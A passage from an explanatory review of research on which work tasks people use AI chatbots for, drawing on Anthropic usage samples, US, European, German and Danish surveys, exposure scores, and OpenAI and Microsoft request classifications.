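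Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) allows a comparison of this kind for one sort of work. Anthropic sorted about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 by task and set them beside estimates of how researchers spend their time. The Korean developer community PyTorchKR gives the main figures in its summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026):

| Research work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Sessions ÷ time |
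|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 1.2 |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 2.0 |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 0.4 |

In the general Claude products, scientists have about as many sessions for writing as for data analysis, but relative to the time each task takes, they use Claude much more for writing. Data gathering takes as much time as analysis but has about a third as many sessions, partly because much of it happens in laboratories and clinics. In Claude Code, the coding tool, data analysis had 48.1% of sessions and writing 17.6%.

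The scientists also used Claude relatively little for generating ideas, although those in an accompanying survey rated idea generation among the most important parts of research. This seems to conflict with the finding that idea generation is the strongest correlate of use. Both can be true, because Gemini rated whole tasks while Anthropic classified what happened in each session. People doing a task that needs many ideas may use Claude for its data or prose. In the science data, the classifier picked the right task for only 69% of 5,000 invented sessions, although the broad categories in the table held up well when Anthropic kept only its most confident labels.

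### Creative work and creative play

The usage data include people who are not working, and this could matter more for creativity than for the other characteristics. Anthropic (2026) found that more than 80% of the Claude conversations that produced creative writing were personal and 13% were for work. Fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry made up most of the personal ones. A personal conversation about a short story would match an O*NET task for professional writers, which has a high creativity score.

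So part of the link between creativity and use may come from people writing for pleasure. The June figures are from a later period than the study's data, and nobody has published how many of the creative conversations in the earlier data were personal. But creative and cultural tasks made up about 20% of conversations in that sample, enough for hobby writing to shift the result. Repeating the study with only work conversations would show how much hobby writing affected it.

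### Later samples

Agarwal and colleagues describe their analysis as a snapshot. The data date from the winter of 2024–25, and Anthropic has published several newer samples since. They contain no creativity or routineness scores, but they do show whether use is still as concentrated and whether the mix of tasks is the same. The usual measure of concentration is the share of conversations that go to the ten most common tasks:

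| Sample | Ten largest tasks, Claude.ai | Ten largest tasks, API | Computing tasks, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 21% | – | 37% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 40% |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% | – |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% | 34% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% | 35% |
| Spring 2026 | – | – | about 30% |

Claude.ai is the chat product, and businesses and programmers use the API to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic's figures for computing are higher than those Yin and Ogut calculated from its releases, but both sets rise and then fall.

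Use of the chat product became slightly more concentrated during 2025. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that correcting software errors made up 6% of conversations in November 2025, and that education tasks had grown from 9% to 15% since January. Concentration then fell. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) found that the ten most common tasks had a 19% share in February 2026, down from 24% in November and below the level at the start of 2025.

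Part of the drop came from programmers moving from the chat window to Claude Code, whose traffic counts as API traffic. Claude Code also splits a job into many small requests that the classifier labels as different tasks, so the API figure of 33% probably understates how much of that traffic is programming. The rest of the drop has more to do with who was using Claude and for what. Anthropic reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because of winter holidays, and that personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Work therefore stayed at about 46% of conversations while the share from the ten largest tasks fell.

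The range of tasks has hardly widened. Appel and colleagues counted more than 3,000 tasks in November 2025, about as many as the original study covers, and Anthropic found that almost every task in the February 2026 sample had appeared in an earlier one. About 49% of jobs have now had at least a quarter of their tasks appear in the data, up from 36% in the first release. But the newer figure pools all the samples, so it would have risen even if people's habits had stayed the same.

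The typical request to Claude.ai has become a little less demanding. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average US wage for the tasks people brought to it fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, and the schooling needed to understand their prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Anthropic attributes most of the wage change to more simple factual questions, such as those about sports results and the weather, and to programming leaving the chat product. Both shifts are small, but in June Anthropic again described its most recent users as bringing lower-paid tasks than the technical early adopters. The study's data come from those early adopters, so repeating the analysis on 2026 Claude.ai conversations might well show weaker links between use and both complexity and cognitive demand.

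In business use through the API, by contrast, the ten largest tasks took a growing share of traffic, and office and administrative tasks rose to 13% of it by November 2025. Appel and colleagues read this as a sign that firms are automating back-office routines such as sorting email, processing documents and scheduling. The data behind the October 2025 finding include none of this traffic because Handa and colleagues left out business customers.

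## What workers report, task by task

Use shares from Claude conversations cannot show how likely a worker who does a task is to use AI for it, but the adoption rates in the US survey by Bick and colleagues can. These are the ten highest rates among detailed work activities with at least 20 answers, pooling the four waves from August 2025 to May 2026:

| Activity | Adoption rate | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
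| Read documents to gather technical information | 61.3% | Information |
| Prepare research reports | 60.7% | Information |
| Design integrated computer systems | 59.5% | Design |
| Analyse data to identify trends or relationships | 57.5% | Information |
| Update knowledge about industry or technology trends | 57.1% | Information |
| Conduct quantitative failure analyses of operational data | 55.8% | Information |
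| Prepare data for analysis | 55.4% | Information |
| Develop marketing plans or strategies | 55.0% | Design |
| Collaborate with others on design specifications | 54.8% | Design |
| Design websites or web applications | 54.6% | Design |

At the other end, ten activities have a rate of 0%. Seven are physical work or hands-on care, such as driving trucks, collecting specimens from patients, preparing treatment areas and inspecting electrical systems for defects. The other three are presenting menus to customers, arranging deliveries and recording service or repair work. A chatbot could plausibly help with the last two.

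Small samples make both ends of the ranking imprecise. If the true rate for an activity were 10%, there would be a 12% chance (0.9^20) that none of 20 respondents used AI for it, so some of the zeros are probably due to chance. The ten highest rates are within seven points of one another, less than the margin of error for an activity with a hundred answers, so their order means little. But the difference between the two lists is much too large to be due to chance.

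### Creative or informational?

The last column of the table roughly sorts the ten activities. Six mainly involve finding, analysing or writing up information, though one of these, preparing data for analysis, is often fairly repetitive. The other four involve designing or planning something new. Three of those are close to software or product design, and none is artistic.

The pattern is similar for O*NET's 37 broad work activities, for which Bick and colleagues also calculated rates. Among the ten activities that are mental processes, creative thinking ranks third, behind developing objectives and strategies and behind analysing data. It is just ahead of updating knowledge and of making decisions and solving problems. Scheduling work and checking compliance rank last. O*NET's definition of creative thinking includes designing systems and products as well as artistic work, so software design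 probably contributes to its high rank.

The survey therefore supports part of the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that idea generation and information processing had the strongest links with use in the Claude data. Workers report using AI a great deal for creative thinking, and at least as much for analysis and strategy. The survey covers only activities at work, so its rates exclude hobby writing, which may have raised creativity's ranking in the Claude data.

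This comparison is loose because Bick and colleagues did not score their activities for creativity, complexity or routineness. Their adoption rates are available to download, so someone could add Gemini's scores and calculate the same correlations. That would test the finding on data that no chat classifier had sorted.

### Many tasks, but few users for each

Adoption is spread widely and thinly. Weighting each activity by how many respondents perform it, the rates fall into these bands:

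| Adoption rate | Share of activities |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 25.7% |
| 10–20% | 31.2% |
| 20–30% | 21.6% |
| 30–40% | 10.5% |
| 40–50% | 8.1% |
| Over 50% | 2.8% |

No activity has a rate of regular AI use above 70%. Even among people who read technical documents, nearly four in ten do not regularly use AI for that task. Bick and colleagues describe current adoption as "widespread but shallow".

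Rates for whole occupations are much higher, including 87.3% for computer and information research scientists and 78.7% for market research analysts and marketing specialists. An occupation's rate counts everyone who uses AI for any part of the job, so most workers in an occupation can use AI even if no single task has most of them using it. Suppose each worker does five tasks and has a 30% chance of using AI for each, independently of the others. Then 83% of them would use AI for at least one task. The true figure would be lower, because someone who uses AI for one task is more likely to use it for another.

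### Abstract and repetitive work in Europe

The European Working Conditions Survey adds information missing from the US rates because it asked workers how abstract and how repetitive their jobs were. Most of the fieldwork took place in the first half of 2024, so Henseke's results describe an early stage of AI use. On average, 12% of workers in the 35 countries used AI at work, with national figures from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

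Henseke mainly asks how well an occupation's exposure to AI predicts whether its workers use it. Exposure is the share of an occupation's jobs that language models could help with substantially, as rated by language models. In the least exposed fifth, 1.5% of workers used AI, against almost 25% in the most exposed fifth. Among workers of the same age, sex and country, use is 10.1 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of exposure. This gap falls to 6.6 points after also allowing for education, seniority and computer use, and to 4.9 after adding industry and workplace. Some of the link between exposure and use therefore reflects the kinds of people and firms found in exposed occupations.

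Henseke then tested what makes this link stronger or weaker, using a model of this form:

use = β₁ × exposure + β₂ × M + β₃ × (exposure × M) + controls

M is a characteristic of the worker or job, such as how abstract the job is. The coefficient β₂ is the *direct effect* of M, meaning the difference it makes in an occupation of average exposure. The coefficient β₃ shows how much M changes the slope, or how much more use rises with exposure when M is high. Henseke estimated β₃ for each characteristic separately and then for all of them together, for about 28,000 employees:

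| Characteristic | β₃, on its own | β₃, all together |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract work | +0.031 | +0.019 |
| Routine work | −0.007 | −0.005 |
| Freedom over order, method and speed | +0.017 | +0.004 |
| Say in decisions at the workplace | +0.025 | +0.016 |
| Tertiary education | +0.038 | +0.027 |

Abstract work, a say in decisions and tertiary education strengthen the link between exposure and use, even when the model includes the other characteristics. Freedom over one's own tasks strengthens it only when the model leaves out the other characteristics, probably because people with that freedom also tend to have abstract jobs and a say in decisions. Routine work makes no statistically significant difference in either case.

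These coefficients are easy to misread as direct effects. Suppose that the direct effect of abstract work, β₂, were 0.02. A worker whose job is one standard deviation more abstract than a colleague's would be 2 percentage points more likely to use AI in an occupation of average exposure, and 5.1 points (2 + 3.1) more likely in an occupation whose exposure is one standard deviation above average. Suppose also that β₂ for routine work were −0.04. A worker whose job is one standard deviation more routine would be 4 points less likely to use AI at average exposure and 4.7 points less likely at the higher exposure. Routine work would therefore reduce AI use at both levels, even though its β₃ is almost zero.

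The two values of β₂ in this example are invented because Henseke uses the abstract and routine scores as control variables in several models but does not report their coefficients. Henseke does write that, among people in the same occupation, those who use AI do more abstract tasks, which implies a positive direct effect of abstract work. Henseke makes no equivalent statement about routine work, so the study leaves open whether workers with repetitive jobs use AI less than others in the same occupation.

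The study also estimates these effects only from differences within occupations. If office clerks use AI less than engineers because clerks' work is more routine, that gap does not affect the coefficient for routine work, which compares clerks with other clerks. Agarwal and colleagues compared tasks across occupations, so Henseke's result does not contradict theirs.

Even so, the European data are better for separating how demanding a task is from how routine it is. In Gemini's scores, demanding tasks are almost always non-routine, so it was very hard to tell the two apart in the Claude data. Henseke's statistical method makes the abstract and routine scores uncorrelated across the survey, so we can see whether each matters separately. Abstract work strengthens the link between exposure and use, and repetition hardly changes it. This fits the possibility that demanding work leads people to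 use AI, and that routineness seems to matter mainly because routine tasks tend to be undemanding. But "routine" here means repetitive or monotonous, so the result provides little evidence about work that follows explicit rules.

The question's wording may have exaggerated the role of abstract work. Interviewers asked whether people used artificial intelligence "that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT as one example. A worker who had ChatGPT alphabetize a list might have answered no because the task was simple, while someone who used it the same way but thought of their job as complex might have answered yes.

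Comparing countries gives some further support. Exposure predicts use much more strongly in Norway (a slope of 0.16) than in Romania or Portugal (about 0.02). The slope tends to be steeper in countries where jobs are more abstract on average, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for how many workers use computers most of the time. With only 35 countries, many other national differences could explain that correlation.

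### German and Danish surveys

*Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 9,800 German employees, conducted between July and December 2024, in which 64% used AI at work at least occasionally and about 20% used it often or always. These figures are not comparable with the European 12%, because the German survey included speech recognition, diagnostic software and robots that work alongside people, as well as text tools such as ChatGPT.

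Employees with more education and more complex jobs were more likely to use AI. Those with a university degree were about 25 percentage points more likely to use it than those with no qualification, after allowing for age, job complexity and many other characteristics. Between 57% and 60% of AI users worked in occupations classed as complex in the official German classification, compared with 41% of non-users. The background information dates from 2019, before ChatGPT, so it does not reflect changes that AI made to people's jobs. However, complexity is measured for whole occupations, so it does not show which tasks people used AI for.

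Master craftspeople and technicians were about 35 points more likely to use AI than employees without a qualification, a larger gap than for graduates. This complicates the idea that AI is mainly for people with desk jobs, though these workers often combine hands-on work with planning, price quotes and training. The broad definition of AI may explain part of the difference, because it includes robots, which are more common in workshops than in offices.

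Differences between workplaces and regions mattered much less than differences between people. The main exception was the public sector, whose employees were about 7 percentage points less likely to have increased their use of AI since 2019. Only about a third of users said that their employer had introduced their main AI tool. Those users were more likely to use AI often or always (45%, compared with 23% of other users), but the two groups had similar levels of education and job complexity.

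Danish evidence suggests a larger role for employers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 and found that employers' investments, such as in-house chatbots and training, raised adoption and narrowed the gaps between demographic groups. The German study found that workplaces matter little, but encouragement from employers could still have an effect, because the study measured each workplace's size, sector and workforce but not whether the employer encouraged AI.

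The Danish surveys covered only eleven occupations, all chosen because they are exposed to AI. They are useful for studying why only some people in similar jobs use AI, but not for comparing AI use in routine and creative work across the whole economy.

### What exposure scores predict

Exposure scores predict where AI could be useful more directly than measures of abstract work, complexity and education, which describe jobs and people. Bick and colleagues compared six exposure scores with actual adoption.

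Three of the six measures come from the 2024 rubric by Eloundou and colleagues. They differ only in how much weight they give to tasks for which a language model would need additional software. α gives these tasks no weight, β gives them half and ζ gives them full weight. The other three measures apply to whole occupations. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) rated how suitable work was for machine learning. Webb (2020) measured how much descriptions of job tasks overlap with descriptions of patented inventions. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) linked the abilities an occupation requires to what AI systems had been shown to do.

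| Exposure score | Variation explained, occupations | Variation explained, 332 activities |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β | 40.2% | 33.8% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | 49.6% | 43.9% |
| Webb | 22.8% | – |
| Felten and colleagues | 52.9% | – |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 0.6% | – |

The 5% to 53% range that Bick and colleagues give for occupations leaves out the score from 2018, which explains almost nothing.

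How well a score predicts adoption depends heavily on how it treats tasks that need additional software. Today's chatbots can read files, search the web and run code, so many tasks that required a separate program when the raters scored them no longer do. Reading technical documents and analysing data, both near the top of the adoption list, are probably examples. That would explain why ζ, which assumes the most capable AI, predicts adoption far better than α.

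ζ explains 44% of the variation between activities, while idea generation explained 3% in the Claude data, but the two samples differ in ways that make these figures hard to compare. The survey covers driving, patient care and other physical tasks for which almost nobody uses AI, and any score that separates desk work from physical work will predict those low rates. Anthropic's privacy cut-off had already removed most such tasks from the Claude data. Combining tasks into 332 broader activities also averages out much of the chance variation that weakens a correlation across thousands of individual tasks.

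Even the best score leaves large differences unexplained. Bick and colleagues used ζ to predict a rate for each activity and listed those with the largest errors. Eight activities on the list share the same predicted rate, 27.8%, the highest prediction that appears there. Their actual rates are very different:

| Activity (predicted rate 27.8%) | Actual rate |
|---|---|
| Develop models of systems, processes or products | 55.5% |
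| Develop business or marketing plans | 52.1% |
| Research laws, precedents or other legal data | 50.1% |
| Evaluate project feasibility | 49.8% |
| Prepare health or medical documents | 14.6% |
| Order medical tests or procedures | 14.3% |
| Assist others to access additional services or resources | 12.3% |
| Estimate project development or operational costs | 10.7% |

The four heavily used activities are open-ended and analytical. Two of the others involve medical records, where Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and liability hold back use. Estimating costs is also analytical, but they think AI may need the organisation's own data to help with it. The task characteristics that Agarwal and colleagues measured might explain some of what exposure scores miss, but those characteristics do not include confidentiality or access to data. The list exaggerates how far predictions usually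 miss because it consists of the largest errors.

Bick and colleagues set out a simple model of why use differs from exposure. A worker uses AI for a task if the gain in productivity is greater than the cost of using it:

g_t > μ_t + ξ_i + ε_it

Here g_t is the gain from using AI for task *t*. The cost has three parts: μ_t, a barrier that everyone doing the task faces, such as a ban on sharing confidential data; ξ_i, worker *i*'s reluctance or lack of skill; and ε_it, anything specific to that worker doing that task.

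Suppose that AI saves 30 minutes on a report and that checking its work takes everyone 10 minutes. An analyst who already knows how to use a chatbot might need another 5 minutes to work out what to ask, for a total of 15, and would use it. A colleague who needs 25 minutes for that step would spend 35 in total and would not use it. Exposure scores try to estimate only the time saved, g_t, so they can be wrong about who uses AI even when they are right about what it can do.

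*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same German survey as Arntz and colleagues. Exposure alone explained 14% of the differences in AI use between occupations. An index that also accounts for how productive workers are relative to their pay, and how costly AI is to use for each task, explained almost 60%. The idea is that firms have less reason to use AI, even for a task it does well, if a worker does that task well for a modest wage.

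Part of that improvement comes from how the index was built. Lindenlaub and colleagues could not observe the cost of using AI for a task, so they inferred it from how much workers used AI. The index therefore already contains information about the adoption it is meant to predict. A fairer test would estimate the costs from one group of workers, or one year, and predict use in another.

### The task or the worker?

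The comparisons so far have been between average rates for tasks or occupations. Bick and colleagues also looked at about 55,600 individual worker–task pairs, such as one accountant preparing one kind of report. The outcome for each pair is whether the worker uses AI for that task.

| What the model knows | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| The task | 11.2% |
| The task, plus the worker's age, sex, race and education | 12.7% |
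| The task, plus which individual worker it is | 44.0% |

The task explains only about 11% of the variation. Separately, a worker's detailed occupation explains 11.1%, and the ζ exposure score explains 2.8%.

Tasks can matter a lot even when R² is only 11%, because large differences in rates can produce a small R² when the outcome is yes or no. Suppose half of all tasks have an adoption rate of 10% and the other half 40%. People would be four times as likely to use AI for the second group, yet knowing a task's group would explain only 12% of the variation, because answers would still vary widely within each group.

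The US figures work in much the same way. If we take the midpoint of each band in the table of adoption rates, the average rate is about 20%, and differences between activities account for about 11% of the variation in individual answers. This share is what one would expect from activities whose rates range from 0% to about 60%.

The jump to 44% shows that some people tend to use AI for many of their tasks while others use it for none. Much of this is the difference between users and non-users, since anyone who does not use AI at work has a "no" for every task. If 43% of workers use AI and they use it for 47% of their tasks, the average adoption rate is about 20%, as in the survey. Knowing only whether each worker is a user would then explain about a third of the variation. This rough calculation suggests that differences between users in how many tasks they use AI for matter less.

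Besides personality, the worker's contribution also includes the effects of occupation, employer and rules about AI. Each person has only one of each, so their effects are counted as part of the worker's contribution. Someone whose job consists entirely of tasks that suit AI is also more likely to have started using it. The 44% therefore cannot be divided neatly into a part due to the task and a part due to the person.

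Age, sex, race and education add little explanatory power, although there is evidence of large demographic gaps in use. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers between November 2023 and January 2024 and found that women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. According to Henseke, the gap remained when they compared coworkers in the same workplace with the same mix of tasks, so differences in tasks cannot explain it. But if 40% of people overall use the tool, a 16-point gap between two equally large groups explains less than 3% of the variation in use, so a gap that matters a great deal for fairness can still be a poor guide to what any one person does.

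Danish workers also reported that employers' restrictions and a need for training limited their use of generative AI. Both would help explain why two people doing the same task differ in how much they use it.

Workers differ even more in how much they gain from AI than in whether they use it. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 US workers in the summer of 2026 and found that 45% used AI for work at least once a month, the same figure Bick and colleagues found in May. Only 9% of workers said AI saved them eight hours a week or more, but this group accounted for more than half of all hours saved.

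### Does experience with one task lead to others?

Workers may differ partly because using AI for one task teaches people how to use it for others. They learn what to ask, when to distrust the answer and how to fit the tool into their work. If so, AI use could spread over time to tasks where it is rare today, including routine ones. In the model above, experience would lower ξ_i, a worker's personal cost of using AI. Bick and colleagues looked for this effect in three ways.

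Among 6,565 workers who used AI for at least one task, those who had been using it six months earlier used it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users. The comparison adjusts for occupation, age, sex and the number of tasks people perform. Bick and colleagues describe this as a 9% increase, but they calculate it relative to the 4.7 tasks that an average worker performs. Relative to the number of tasks for which people use AI, the increase is probably about a fifth.

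People who start using a new technology early may like it more, and they might have used it for more tasks from the start. Bick and colleagues therefore needed something that made some workers more likely to use AI but was unrelated to their enthusiasm. They used the adoption rates of other people doing the same tasks.

Suppose two workers in the same broad field both meet clients. The first also prepares research reports and analyses data, tasks for which other people use AI about 59% of the time. The second also inspects premises and checks documents, for which other people use it about 7% of the time. Even if both workers are equally keen, the first is likely to have more experience with AI because of the job. If the first worker also uses AI more when preparing to meet clients, this suggests that the experience has carried over. Economists call other people's adoption rate for a worker's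 other tasks an *instrument*, because it affects the worker's AI use without depending on the worker's own choices.

By this method, when a worker's AI use in other tasks rises by 10 percentage points, the chance of using it for the task in question rises by 7.0 points, or by 5.5 points when comparing only workers in the same broad occupational group.

The method assumes that people who like new technology do not end up in jobs with more AI-friendly tasks. That assumption could easily fail within broad occupation groups. For example, "business and financial operations" includes both financial analysts and insurance adjusters, and someone who enjoys working with software may be more likely to become an analyst. Comparing people within the same detailed occupation would be much safer. When Bick and colleagues did this, the estimate fell from 5.5 points to 1.3, with a margin of error of about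 6.7 points either way, so it is compatible with a large effect of experience and with none. The estimate is imprecise because people in the same detailed occupation do such similar tasks. Bick and colleagues put it in an appendix and call it unreliable.

The same approach suggests that using AI at work makes people 50 percentage points more likely to use it at home (with a margin of error of about 25 points either way). Workers whose jobs made them more likely to use AI were also more likely to use it outside work. Home use is a useful check because an employer's rules and software licences mostly do not apply there. But the estimate again comes from comparing people only within broad occupational groups, so it depends on the same assumption about who chooses which job.

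AI use in one task can also encourage use in others without any learning. An employer who buys chatbot licences because staff write many reports also makes it easier for them to use AI for their other work. Tasks also overlap, so someone who has AI analyse sales figures for a report may tick both "analyse data" and "prepare research reports" after a single conversation.

Among people who use AI for work, average weekly hours spent using it stayed flat between November 2024 and May 2026. Those hours should have grown if workers were steadily using AI for more of their tasks as they gained experience. But the share of workers using AI grew, and new users probably use it less, so they could be lowering the average and hiding an increase among experienced users. Following the same workers from one survey to the next would show whether experienced users' hours grew.

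## Which part of a demanding task people hand to AI

More than half of the US workers who develop marketing plans or strategies say they regularly use AI for it, and a language model would probably rate the task as highly creative. Neither fact reveals what those workers ask the AI to do. Much of the work on a marketing plan is not creative at all. Here are six of its steps, with invented creativity scores on the ten-point scale that Agarwal and colleagues used:

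| Step | Creativity |
|---|---|
| Collect competitors' prices | 2 |
| Choose which customers to aim at | 6 |
| Think up a campaign | 9 |
| Write a draft | 6 |
| Shorten it and fix the wording | 2 |
| Put the dates into a calendar | 1 |

Suppose the task as a whole scores 7 for creativity and a classifier matches 100 conversations to it. People ask for campaign ideas (creativity 9) in 10 of them, a draft (6) in 20, and shorter or cleaner wording (2) in 70. A study that scores whole tasks would give all 100 conversations a creativity score of 7, but the requests average 3.5.

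The error can also go the other way. A payroll clerk who asks for tactful wording for a letter about an overpayment is making a fairly creative request, but the conversation may count towards a routine payroll task. Heavy use in creative tasks therefore does not show that AI does the creative part. To find out, researchers have to look at the requests themselves, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have all published some evidence on them.

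### Writing requests are mostly edits

Writing is the most common use of ChatGPT at work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about 1.1 million messages that consumer users sent between May 2024 and June 2025. Writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. Over the whole period, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, rather than write something new, in about two-thirds of writing messages. Co-author Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most "writing" use was summarising, critiquing, shortening or translating.

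The two-thirds figure covers personal messages as well as work. The researchers also counted "argument or summary generation" as changing the user's text, along with editing and translation, but someone who asks for an argument may have supplied no text. The true share of edits could therefore be somewhat lower.

Microsoft's data on its chatbot for businesses come almost entirely from work. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Microsoft researchers classified 175,274 prompts from 16 to 22 February 2026, taking one prompt from each conversation so that a long editing session counts only once. Almost a quarter of the prompts asked for edits to a text. Ideation and planning, summaries and help with meetings together came to about 7%. The researchers also broke the requests down by type of job:

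| Type of request | Marketing and advertising | Creative arts and entertainment | Human resources and administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up information | 26% | 33% | 28% |
| Refining content | 35% | 26% | 31% |
| Generating content | 15% | 16% | 12% |
| Ideation and planning | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Marketing staff ask for refinements more than twice as often as for new content and more than ten times as often as for ideas. People in creative and administrative jobs bring much the same mix of requests to Microsoft's chatbot. If AI were mainly supplying the creative part of creative work, the two groups' requests should differ more.

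Interviews with users give a similar impression. In *Beyond Training* (2025), workers who had Microsoft's Copilot often used it to refine emails and reports and adjust their tone. Nobody complained about its help with writing, but four of the six comments about its help with presentations were negative.

OpenAI's business customers use ChatGPT for a wider range of work. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, sent six months after each adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, with data running to March 2026. Documentation and technical writing, technical digital work, and drafting messages accounted for the largest shares. Many users also asked about market research, but they sent fewer messages about it. So workers do try ChatGPT in the early stages of a project, but they use it less there.

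None of these labels reliably shows who wrote the text. When someone asks AI for a complete report and then for changes, the later messages can look like requests to edit the person's own writing, even though the AI wrote every word. OpenAI and Microsoft both gave their classifiers some of the surrounding messages, which should reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

### Asking for advice and asking for output

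Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted. *Asking* means seeking information or advice, *doing* means wanting ChatGPT to produce something, and *expressing* covers the rest, such as sharing a feeling. In the consumer product, between May 2024 and June 2025, the messages divided like this:

| | All messages | Work-related messages |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | 49% | 35% |
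| Doing | 40% | 56% |
| Expressing | 11% | 9% |

At work, people mostly want output. But "doing" includes rewriting an email more formally and pulling names and dates from a text into a table, as well as writing a program. About 35% of work-related messages were both "doing" and writing, which is five-eighths of the 56% that were "doing". If the two-thirds figure for edits also holds at work, much of this output is a revised version of something the user already had.

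"Asking" is harder to interpret. A manager who asks a chatbot what to look for in a health plan still makes the decision but may adopt the chatbot's criteria, and choosing the criteria can be the hardest part.

### The user's goal and the chatbot's action

Microsoft's separate labels for the user's goal and the chatbot's action help with this difficulty. Tomlinson and colleagues studied Bing Copilot conversations from January to September 2024 and found that in 40% of them, the work activities in the user's goal did not overlap with those in the chatbot's action. Users were trying to find something out or get something done, and the chatbot explained and advised. Researching healthcare issues was about 20 times as common among users' goals as among the chatbot's actions, while coaching others was about 11 times as common among the chatbot's actions.

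A chatbot used for a demanding task may therefore have done only the easy part. But even when it just advises, it may do most of the thinking, for example by giving good advice on a diagnosis.

In the business product in February 2026, editing was the largest category of both users' goals (22%) and the chatbot's actions (16%). Here people hand over the editing itself. Developing business or marketing plans rounded to 0% of both. Few people write such plans, and the classifier probably counts much of the work on them as editing or looking up information.

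Much depends on how the classifier labels a request. Tomlinson and colleagues' instructions to their classifier include the example of a person who asks the chatbot to spellcheck a research paper. One instruction describes the user's goal as editing written materials, while another notes that the overarching goal may be writing research papers. Both descriptions are reasonable, but under the second, a spelling check counts as evidence that people use AI for research.

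For each match, the study also had a model rate how much of the activity the chatbot could do, given the ability it had displayed, on a six-point scale from "none" to "complete". Averaged over the activities in each of 22 broad job groups, the share of conversations rated "moderate" or higher ranged from 38% to 51%. In roughly half the conversations or more, then, the chatbot showed it could do only a limited part of the work. This evidence is weak because the model's ratings agreed poorly with those of human annotators, with agreement scores from 0 (no better than chance) to 0.49.

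People sometimes use AI often for work it does less well, such as visual work. Graphic designers, animators and craft artists ranked in the top 3% of occupations when Tomlinson and colleagues counted only whether people used the chatbot for their kinds of work, but fell to the middle once the score included how often it finished the job and how much of the activity it could handle. Image tools have improved a great deal since 2024, so the gap between use and success has probably narrowed.

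### How demanding the requests are

Anthropic's January 2026 report tried to measure the difficulty of each request directly. Appel and colleagues point out that "debugging" in O*NET could mean fixing one small error or reworking an entire program. They had Claude read a million Claude.ai conversations from 13 to 20 November 2025 and answer a fixed set of questions about each one. These are the averages for all conversations and for two types of request:

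| Claude's estimate | All conversations | Software development | Managing personal life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time a person would need without AI | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Time needed with AI | 15.4 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 14.7 minutes |
| User could have done it alone | 88% | 82% | 96% |
| Schooling needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 years | 13.8 years | 9.1 years |
| Freedom the user gave Claude to decide (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
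| Claude completed the task | 67% | 61% | 78% |

People using Claude.ai seem to hand over substantial pieces of work, averaging three hours, though a few very long jobs may pull up that figure. They could usually have done the work themselves, which suggests they mostly use Claude to save effort and only occasionally to do something beyond their ability.

Claude saves more time on harder work, but it also fails more often. Tasks whose prompts need 12 years of schooling to understand went about 9 times as fast with Claude, and those needing 16 years about 12 times as fast. Claude succeeded at 70% of tasks below high-school level and 66% of college-level tasks. Appel and colleagues found that Claude still saved more time on harder tasks after they allowed for failures.

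The advantage of handing over demanding work depends on the measure. Working 9 times as fast removes 89% of the time a job takes, and working 12 times as fast removes 92%. If a failed attempt saves nothing, multiplying by the success rates lowers these savings to 62% and 61%, which are nearly the same. This comparison is rough because the 70% success rate applies to slightly easier tasks than the ninefold speed-up. On this estimate, handing over demanding work saves more time mainly because the work takes longer to begin with.

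Success also declines as jobs get longer, but slowly. Extending the trend, Appel and colleagues estimate that Claude.ai would succeed half the time on jobs that take a person about 19 hours. They suggest that conversation breaks a long job into smaller steps and lets the user correct course between them. If so, the user still does some of the demanding work by dividing up the job and judging each piece. People also probably avoid bringing jobs they expect to fail, so these success rates would be lower for a random selection of work. Newer models would do better on the same jobs.

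The schooling measure reflects how hard the whole prompt is to read, including any text the user pastes in, so it can overstate how hard the request is. If a lawyer pastes in a contract and asks for a summary, the request is very simple, but the prompt takes many years of education to understand.

### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic also classifies conversations by how the user and Claude work together. *Automation* covers conversations in which the user gives Claude a task and it completes the task with little discussion ("directive" use), or in which the user only passes back feedback as needed. *Augmentation* covers learning about a subject, working through a task together, and having Claude check the user's own work. Anthropic (2026), in its summary of the January report, gives these shares for Claude.ai during 2025:

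| Month | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January | 55% | 41% |
| March | 55% | 42% |
| August | 47% | 49% |
| November | 52% | 45% |

People stay involved in the work in about half of conversations. The change between months is hard to interpret, because Anthropic added features during the autumn that may have encouraged collaboration, and it used a newer model to classify the November sample.

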